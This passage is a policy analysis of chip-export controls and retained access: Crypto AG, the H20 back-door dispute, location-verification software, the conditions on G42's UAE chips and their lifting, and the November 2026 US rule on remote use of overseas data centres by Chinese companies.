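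The committee concluded that this cooperation was legal but that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did. It also criticised the intelligence service for not telling any defence minister before the one in office in 2019. Many customers had bought from Crypto because Switzerland was neutral, but the Swiss government did not protect them, since the few officials who knew about the secret access were using it themselves.

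The inquiry committee believed that Crypto had never sold machines with weak encryption to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and even influence its design. It said the authorities could do this only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland, and that buying encryption from foreign suppliers was therefore irresponsible.

But buying from a domestic supplier is not enough to ensure security. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary, notes that the committee also learned of a second Swiss manufacturer, which had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec. The Defence Department closed the security gap after learning of it, which suggests that being able to examine equipment matters more than the maker's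 nationality. Few countries could apply the committee's advice to AI chips anyway, because hardly any can make advanced ones.

### How far the precedent reaches

Crypto AG is the strongest precedent for a buyer's fear of spying because almost everything that might have reassured a buyer proved unreliable. The company was private and based in a neutral country, most of its staff believed in the product, and its executives denied the charges convincingly. The buyers had not agreed to any access, most could not check for it, and some were allies of the countries spying on them. NVIDIA's denials are therefore weak evidence on their own, even if everyone who makes them is sincere.

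The Crypto AG case is not evidence that Nvidia has done the same, and the technology differs in a way that helps today's buyers. Crypto AG's machines did not have to send anything to the CIA, because their owners were already broadcasting the weakly encrypted messages. A chip that reports its location or responds to a shutdown command has to exchange signals with someone, and a careful data centre operator can look for that traffic and block it. A closer modern equivalent to Crypto AG's machines would be a flaw in the encryption that protects data on the chips, which might produce no suspicious traffic.

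### When outsiders take over lawful access

Access can also harm a buyer when neither the supplier nor its government intends to spy. Telephone networks commonly include a lawful interception system, which lets police with legal authority listen to calls. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used this kind of system to tap more than 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone network in Greece. The targets included the prime minister and the mayor of Athens, according to *The Athens affair* (2007). EDRi's *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece* also lists ministers, the heads of the army and police, journalists and lawyers.

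Vodafone had not bought the interception option for its Ericsson equipment, but an earlier software upgrade had installed the part that copies calls. Vodafone did not have the companion system that would have recorded the taps. The intruders secretly activated the copying function, sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones and hid the changes. Ericsson found the intruders' software in March 2005, after a fault with text messages, but Vodafone removed it before the police could trace who was listening. Greek investigators later linked some of the phones to the US embassy. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

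The Greek network was vulnerable because it contained a powerful function that its owner had not ordered and was not monitoring. A location check that the owner knows about would attract intruders less, since it reveals little, but a remote shutdown function would attract them much more, because they could use it to stop every machine it covered.

### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with American export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also cited US lawmakers' demand for tracking in exported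 chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control.

The regulator based its public case on NVIDIA's alleged capabilities and on what Congress might require. It did not identify a back door in an actual H20. Less than five months later, NVIDIA announced location software, which makes the claim about tracking more plausible, but that software cannot switch a chip off.

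In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. NVIDIA's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, which the company blamed on geopolitics and stronger competition in China. In September the regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for their market. President Trump agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese officials at first held these up too, then reportedly approved some purchases by large companies in January 2026.

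Fear of back doors probably accounted for little of the lost business, at least among the companies that wanted the chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and remote use provided almost half of China's AI computing power. A smuggled NVIDIA chip would have the same back door as a legal one, and a Chinese company that rents chips abroad exposes its work even more. The reported H200 approvals are also hard to reconcile with a belief that NVIDIA's hardware was too dangerous to use.

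Industrial policy explains the pattern better. China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20, when the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. Discouraging those sales left more of the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But the security concern may also have been sincere, since a Chinese ministry would have good reason to avoid American chips for secret work. Nobody can divide the lost sales neatly between these motives, because American restrictions, official advice and Chinese competition overlapped.

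The episode showed that a proposal for retained access can do harm before it becomes law. The Chip Security Act was less than three months old and had not moved through Congress, but it had already given the Chinese regulator a defensible reason to question NVIDIA's products.

### Trackers in the boxes

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported the hidden trackers mentioned in the previous section. According to Reason, Reuters could not establish how common the practice was or which agencies were involved, though it named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants. Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

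That statement may well be true, but it would not reassure a buyer much. A government can put a tracker in a shipment without involving the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's promise covers only its own conduct. *Reason* notes that investigators need either a warrant or the company's consent. With a warrant, they can act without the company's knowledge. An honest foreign customer has no chance to object under these rules.

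The trackers nonetheless gave only narrow access, since they showed where the goods went but not what data the chips later processed. Keeping trackers secret helps to catch a particular smuggler, but doing so routinely in trade would be a poor choice, because each discovery would make the supplier's other assurances harder to believe.

### Is disclosed location software a back door?

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It argues that any such control would help hackers and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The NSA introduced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt communications such as phone calls. The government had the keys held in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt the calls.

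Clipper failed quickly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data that investigators needed, and so keep the strong encryption while locking the government out. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. Blaze's finding is a better warning for designers of location checks, since a control can burden every honest customer and still fail to stop a cheat.

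The Center also argues that chips with location checks would be sold to American and allied users too, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to locate chips in military or other sensitive systems. A worse flaw might let the attacker disable them. The Center adds that the 2025 Senate bill required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips, and it fears that this would lead to a kill switch.

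The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a back door is hidden and undocumented, whereas the location software would be open and under the chip owner's control. The software would use the secure channels that chips already have for proving their identity, and it could not read customers' data or slow their work. Clipper, by contrast, needed new hardware, relied on a secret algorithm and was designed to give the government access to private conversations.

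The Action Fund is right about the definition, because a disclosed program that only answers a timing check is not a back door in any useful sense. NVIDIA largely concedes this in its post, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The post's arguments are good against kill switches but weak against location checks. The Center's claim that the bill would require extra components also looks weak for the ping method, which can work with the keys already in the chips.

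It is harder to call the software "optional", because NVIDIA's new rule makes it a condition of doing business for neoclouds outside the United States. Those customers know about the software but can no longer freely refuse it. The Action Fund's position also has a tension, because if owners fully control the software, a smuggler can turn it off. The check can still work if owners can stop the chip from responding but can't forge its response. This design leaves owners in control of their machines and still makes cheating risky.

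The Action Fund's privacy argument is less convincing now. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June 2026 version of the bill would allow a government register. That register would give the US government far more information than the Action Fund describes, though it is not a back door either.

The security critics' best point is that a later update could turn harmless location software into something that interferes with the chip. Publishing the code helps only if the buyer can confirm that the published version is the one running and can examine each update before installing it. A large cloud company could probably do this, but a small ministry with a few hundred chips would need an outside reviewer. The experience of Crypto AG's customers suggests that the ministry should not use a reviewer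 the supplier recommends.

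## American chips in Emirati data centres: conditions imposed, then lifted

An exporting state can keep access to the chips it sells without special software by writing that access into the terms of export, so that a buyer who wants more chips has to open its buildings and records. The United States drew up such terms for foreign data centres in 2024, and in 2025 it attached conditions to chips for G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It lifted most of those conditions in July 2026.

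### The 2024 template

In September 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User programme, which already covered some companies in China and India, to data centres. As BIS explained in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), an operator that passed one thorough review could receive chips without a separate licence for each sale. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would judge applications together, and all four had to agree before one was approved.

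In return, the US government would get broad access. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to describe their security and networks, disclose dealings with blacklisted organisations and, unless the law forbade it, list their current and potential customers. The host country's government also had to give Washington assurances about how the operator would use the technology. An approved operator then had to:

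- allow US officials to review its records and its site;
- report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them, and what its current customers were doing with them;
- keep the chips at its own authorised sites.

BIS would add conditions to suit each case. Its examples included a ban on access for anyone working for a blacklisted company and a limit on the computing power an operator could sell to countries of concern.

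This was mainly access to customer records, backed by inspections, and it was slow. Suppose the start-up in the imagined data centre rented its 6,000 chips in January and February. The operator's report would not be due until 15 July, and because the rule covered current customers, the operator might leave out one that had already gone. An inspector with the site's logs could still find the start-up, so the reports would have been much less useful without inspections.

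In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration revised the programme as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Operators no longer had to describe how they used their computing power, and those from the closest American allies no longer had to report their customers. But the security standards became much more detailed. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* banned windows in server rooms. They required a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed equipment to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Applicants from countries other than the closest allies had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring ping times to nearby secure servers,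 the method now in the Chip Security Act.

The programme hardly operated. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In May 2026 the official list of validated end users named five companies in China and India but no data centre. The guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026. In November BIS formally removed most of the January 2025 rule, including the legal category for advanced model weights, on which several of the guidelines depended, as Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Apparently nobody ever operated under the strictest monitoring terms that Washington had written for foreign data centres, so there is no record of whether they worked.

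### Assurances to Microsoft, conditions from Commerce

G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, obtained American chips by another route. American officials had long worried about its links to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Fortune (2023) that the company would stop buying hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers for its data centres.

A few months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with the Biden administration's support. The two companies announced a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use, but they did not publish it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The arrangement gave Microsoft a close view of G42, but Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the partnership. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the investment as part of Microsoft's strategy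 to lead the world in AI cloud infrastructure. That interest gave Microsoft good reason to fix any problems it found, but also some reason not to disclose them.

CSIS also found that Emirati officials accepted the security argument for American export controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them and by the category it had placed their country in. This suggests that delay and status bothered the officials more than monitoring did.

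In October 2025, after the Trump administration had reportedly left G42 out of a deal to export NVIDIA chips, the company argued that its security procedures allowed it to own the most advanced chips as well as house them, as Semafor reported in *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Ownership affects retained access because an American company keeps the customer records if Microsoft owns the chips in an Abu Dhabi building, whereas the US government has to ask G42 for those records if G42 owns them.

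The Commerce Department approved G42 as an owner the following month. It authorised up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), from an online forum on national security law, estimates that each allocation would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

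The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It reportedly also pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges before approving any sales. According to Just Security, export licences limited Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE. The public knows who could receive the chips and the maximum number, but the department did not publish what G42 had to report or how often, whether American officials could visit, or what would happen after a violation. American law generally keeps such licence details confidential.

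G42 must have known its own terms, so their secrecy did not affect its consent. But its customers could not easily find out what G42 had to report about them. An Emirati bank that rented computing power from G42, for example, would have struggled to learn whether the company had to give the bank's name to Washington.

These conditions also had little time to work. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of chips, of undisclosed size, had reached G42. There is no public evidence that the requirements caught or prevented a violation, but with so few chips delivered in that time, this is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

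### The monitoring that G42 proposed for itself

G42 responded to American doubts by building much of the monitoring itself. In its release on the November 2025 approval, G42 said that a Regulated Technology Environment, approved under BIS guidelines, would govern the chips. This environment is a secured part of G42's computing operations for equipment under American export controls. G42 screens the staff who can enter or log in, records activity continuously, and separates the equipment from its other systems.

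G42 calls the framework a "gold standard" and says it follows the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of American government security controls. The 2025 guidelines were formally stricter because they required an outside assessor to certify each year that a data centre complied with that catalogue to a high level. G42 has not announced a similar certificate.

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan for a system called the Common Operating Picture, which would give "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The system would therefore combine location verification, telemetry and some form of usage audit. No single American rule had required G42 to do all three.

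The most unusual part is a plan to track computing cryptographically. G42 did not explain the method beyond mentioning "token-level tracking", which could refer to the pieces of text that AI models process or to digital credentials attached to each job. One workable design would give every job a signed record of the customer, the chips used and the hours run. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the signed records covered only 225,000, chips would have been idle or running unrecorded jobs for the other 15,000, and power readings could help an inspector tell which.

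This kind of accounting would make it hard to hide a large customer, but it would not reveal who was behind a declared one. If G42 held the signing keys, it could create valid records itself, and outsiders would still have to trust it unless the chips' own attestation independently confirmed the records.

All this was a statement of intent. G42 wrote that it "intends to deploy" the tracking, but gave no timetable, test results or name of an outside assessor. It also promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could range from a live feed in Washington to an occasional meeting. Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, has stressed the word "verified" in describing the controls, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, but no outsider has yet publicly verified the February system.

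Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, nonetheless praised the plan as "unprecedented", The Next Web reported in September 2026. He thought it might spread through Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The plan is at least a counterexample to the claim that foreign buyers will always reject monitoring, since a buyer that badly wanted chips offered more monitoring than the seller had publicly asked for.

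### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from two country groups that face extra restrictions over chemical, biological and missile technology, and added it to a favoured group that includes many American allies. The change also made it easier to export military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

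The new group did not give every Emirati company free access to AI chips. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the licence requirement stays in place except for three kinds of recipient:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

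Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, each of which could have blocked an applicant under the 2024 programme, have no stated role.

G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. BIS explains in the rule that if they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status, so they could remain Emirati and still get approval. The binding text is stricter in that their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a change of ownership alone would not extend it. The rule does not define a US company.

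Approval also does not override the general restrictions on end uses and end users. G42 still may not supply chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. BIS had confirmed in May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever those companies operate. In November BIS added a control on remote use to these restrictions. The next section explains this control.

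So Washington kept many of its prohibitions and gave up much of its means of checking them:

| Access | 2024 data centre programme | G42's licence, November 2025 | G42 under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by US officials | Operator must allow them | Terms not public | No specific requirement |
| Reports to BIS | Twice a year, on chips, use and customers | Required, contents not public | No specific requirement |
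| Limits on remote use by Chinese companies | Set for each operator | Existed, details not public | None specific to G42; a general control since November |
| Security standards | Reviewed before approval | Required, details not public | None specific to G42 |

The change also affects G42's own monitoring, because G42 designed its Regulated Technology Environment to meet its licence obligations. Without a licence, it can keep the environment as it is or relax parts of it without asking BIS.

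BIS expected the rule to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, a saving it valued at 25 hours of work and $950. That is too small to be the reason for the change. The rule gives companies speed and certainty, but it also removes about 50 chances a year for BIS to ask questions or set conditions.

### The case for the change

BIS justified the rule mainly by citing the US alliance with the UAE. The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran for decades, became a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and helped in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It is the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and, according to the rule, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States.

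These are good reasons to reward the UAE but weaker reasons to stop checking its data centres, since a loyal ally can still have a dishonest reseller or a careless cloud company. The more relevant argument is that the UAE now controls sensitive trade well itself. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in this and keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities. If Emirati inspectors reliably catch diversion, American inspections are less necessary. But BIS published no figures on Emirati inspections, seizures or prosecutions with the rule, and it acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit the country's role as a shipping hub.

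Al Kaissi made the bolder claim that the change would strengthen AI security, Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The change could do so if quicker access kept G42 within the American system and away from Huawei, or if it encouraged G42 to finish the monitoring it had promised. Al Kaissi heads one of the two Emirati companies that the rule names, so is not a neutral judge.

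The rule also has a practical argument in its favour, which even its critics partly accept. Disputes among American agencies had delayed chips that Washington had already promised, and Emirati leaders were losing patience. Monitoring combined with unpredictable licensing burdens the buyer far more than monitoring alone. BIS could have addressed this by approving G42 in advance while still requiring reports and visits, much as the 2024 programme intended. The case for faster exports therefore does not by itself justify giving up access.

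### What Washington gave up

An article in Just Security argues that the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". The limits on Chinese companies' remote use of the chips lapsed with the licences. The article also warns that the change could make model weights harder to protect from theft, and that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia.

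The article's point about visibility is convincing, because a ban on supplying Chinese military users is of limited use if BIS learns who the users are only from a tip. Its description of the access as "near-unfettered" is somewhat overstated, given the April 2027 expiry, the remaining end-use restrictions and the licences that other Emirati companies still need. Its warning about remote use was also stronger in July than it is now. But the November control depends on somebody knowing who the customers are, and the July rule did not restore the reports that would have identified them.

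This access was also easy to remove, because a clause in the 2024 programme would release operators from its conditions on any equipment that no longer needed a licence. Access that depends on a licence can therefore end when a government changes its policy, even though the chips stay where they are. Buyers may be reassured that the monitoring need not last for ever, but this is a serious weakness for an exporting state that expects to need the information for the whole life of a chip.

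Emirati business ties to the president's family have made the decision harder to defend. According to Just Security, the UAE's national security adviser bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and the Middle East envoy Steve Witkoff. The November 2025 approvals came after that purchase. The July rule also provided for favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used a digital currency from the same venture to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. None of this proves that the payments secured the policy. But independent inspections would have given the public a reason to trust how the chips were handled without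 having to trust the officials who approved the sale.

The war adds a risk that monitoring cannot remove. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security's article appeared in July. Attacks also make monitoring harder, because American inspectors are less likely to visit a site under fire, and a dishonest owner could report stolen chips as destroyed.

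### Ownership in place of inspection

The April 2027 deadline suggests that the administration hopes to have American ownership of G42 instead of the conditions. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, "mostly owned by U.S. investors", and by September 2026 it was moving in that direction, according to The Next Web.

With American ownership, courts could order the parent company to hand over records, and prosecutors could charge its managers. Future administrations would find these powers harder to give away than a licence condition, because they would rest on general law. But somebody would still have to notice that something was wrong with the chips or customers. The employees accused in the Supermicro case worked for an American company, which made it easier to bring charges afterwards but did not prevent the alleged diversion.

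Much also depends on what counts as American. If thirty American funds each held 2% of G42 and its present royal owner kept the other 40%, American investors would own most of the company, but the royal owner would still be by far the largest shareholder and could probably choose its management. The 2025 guidelines required a closer look at who could influence an operator, including its finances and key managers. However, they were designed to detect Chinese influence, so they would have to be adapted somewhat to test whether G42 had really left Emirati control.

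Ownership could be more intrusive for the UAE than inspection. An inspector who visits twice a year learns about the chips and customers, but a government with authority over the parent company might be able to order it to drop a customer or stop a service, including one that Emirati ministries use. The UAE would keep some leverage because the buildings, the power supply and most of the staff would remain on its territory. Its leaders apparently think the bargain is worthwhile, but a country without the UAE's money and influence in Washington might not get such favourable terms.

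The administration's November deal with Qatar, by contrast, promised continuing BIS oversight. BIS could ask the same of G42 before April, when the bureau has to decide whether to extend the company's authorisation. The obvious condition would be the system G42 itself proposed in February, with an outside assessor to test it and a right for BIS to see the results.

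## Finding out who uses a data centre abroad: the US rule of November 2026

A customer can use a chip from another country. A company in Shenzhen can rent part of a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data over the internet, and download the trained model when the job ends. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. The chips never leave Malaysia, so they would pass every location check.

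For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company called Aolani. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously run only about $100 million of hardware. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, NVIDIA had no objection and described the deal as consistent with American export controls.

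### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed turned remote use into a political issue. The Singaporean firm imported far more NVIDIA chips than NVIDIA later counted at its sites. It is suspected of sending chips to China, which would probably have broken American law. It is also suspected of keeping chips in South-East Asia and renting them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal until November 2026.

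In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the main steps of their investigation:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
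- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and does not disclose what the inspectors found or who Megaspeed's customers were. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. Investigations in Singapore continue.

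The other claims are allegations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped to broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect her of spying for China.

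The June 2025 inspection shows the limits of a site visit. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they need contracts, payment records and logs to discover whether a customer in another country is using the chips.

### How the rule reaches remote customers

BIS's new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, controls the supply of chips rather than treating cloud computing as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

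The rule applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in, whether Norway or Malaysia. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. The rule combines "linked data centres", so an operator cannot get below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Indirect access also counts, so going through a reseller does not remove the need for a licence. The control also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

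The most important provision for this question covers later changes of use. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 chips to serve local banks and, a year later, rents most of them to a company from Shanghai. The original export was legal, but the operator now needs a licence. This requirement applies even to an operator that was not a party to the original sale. BIS can therefore regulate how the chips are used long after the sale.

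Data centres that were already serving covered companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is relying partly on the operators' need for more chips, because many of them signed their contracts when BIS's own published opinions allowed remote use. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators that expect to buy new chips every year still have a strong reason to comply, but those that already have all the chips they want have less reason to.

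A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

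Under this exclusion, an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, but the restriction on serving Chinese companies still applies to it. The rule depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

### How many chips are "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast chips can calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses this formula for a single chip:

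TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles this number because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. A chip can usually work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by their length makes the speeds comparable. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

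NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives an older official estimate that equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is also 15,800 each. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by 15,800 gives 759.5, so 760 H100s would exceed it.

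The newer Blackwell chips reach it much sooner. These figures use NVIDIA's published speeds:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 system | 40,000 | 301 |

A common GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so four racks are just below the threshold and five exceed it. ByteDance's project in Malaysia, with 500 such racks, would be at about 120 times the threshold. In the imagined data centre from the first section, the start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen was using 6,000 chips. If they were H100s, the start-up would be at almost eight times the threshold.

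The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any large training project, while a university group with a few dozen chips would fall far below it. But TPP measures speed, not the amount of work. A customer with 700 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold but could do more than 300 times as much computing as a customer with 800 for one day. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but quite well for running finished models or many smaller experiments.

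### What suppliers and operators have to learn

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Suppliers cannot safely choose not to ask, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts.

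A contract in Norway shows why a customer's name is not enough to identify who uses a data centre. The British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 B200 chips there, about six times the new threshold, to a Singaporean company called Spring. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The deal predates the rule, and Nscale may well have known who owned its largest customer, but an outsider with only the customer list would have seen a company from Singapore.

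Under the new rule, the information would be spread among several parties:

| Party | What it has to find out or receives | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Who will run the data centre and whether it is likely to serve covered companies above the threshold | Customers who arrive after the sale |
| Data centre operator | Who owns and controls each customer, and how much capacity covered companies use | The real owner behind a front company, or a customer's own resale of computing power |
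| BIS | Licence applications, reports for the US exclusion, and whatever an investigation uncovers | Customers of an operator that never applies |

The operator has the hardest job because it has to combine these facts. For example, three small companies might each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Each would account for about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold. If all three secretly belong to one group in Beijing, their total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence. It would also need one if they belonged to three different Chinese groups and the threshold applied to all covered customers together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power, so this part of the rule is probably not clear enough yet.

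The ownership checks also don't match the licence test. Operators have to look for Chinese ownership or control, but whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company whose Chinese founder moved its headquarters to Singapore might fall outside the test, but the operator would have to establish that the headquarters had really moved, because a move on paper presumably wouldn't be enough.

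These checks are the milder kind of usage audit. Unlike continuous monitoring, they don't require anyone to send BIS a live record of who is using which chips. They matter most when a supplier sells chips, an operator accepts a customer, or a customer's use changes. If a Shenzhen company bought the Singaporean start-up in March, the January papers would be out of date, and the operator might not notice for months. Telemetry would not reveal the takeover, because the same chips would keep doing the same work.

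Operators check who owns a customer but don't check the customer's content. This keeps customers' secrets fairly safe, but it also means that a customer that deceives the operator about its owner can probably train whatever it likes.

The exemption for recommender systems is awkward because it depends on what the chips are doing. ByteDance runs TikTok's recommender system and also develops general AI models, so it could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use them at night to train a chatbot. An operator could ask for a written promise not to do this, or look for signs of it in the chips' memory and network use. But to be certain, the operator might have to inspect the software, which most customers would resist.

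### Are G42 and Core42 bound?

The November 2026 rule very probably covers data centres in the UAE that received their chips without a licence. The July 2026 rule left the general restrictions on end uses in place, and the new control is one of them. It applies to data centres "wherever located". If G42 wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, it would need a licence, even though it had received the chips without one. So would the American companies that the July rule approved for the UAE.

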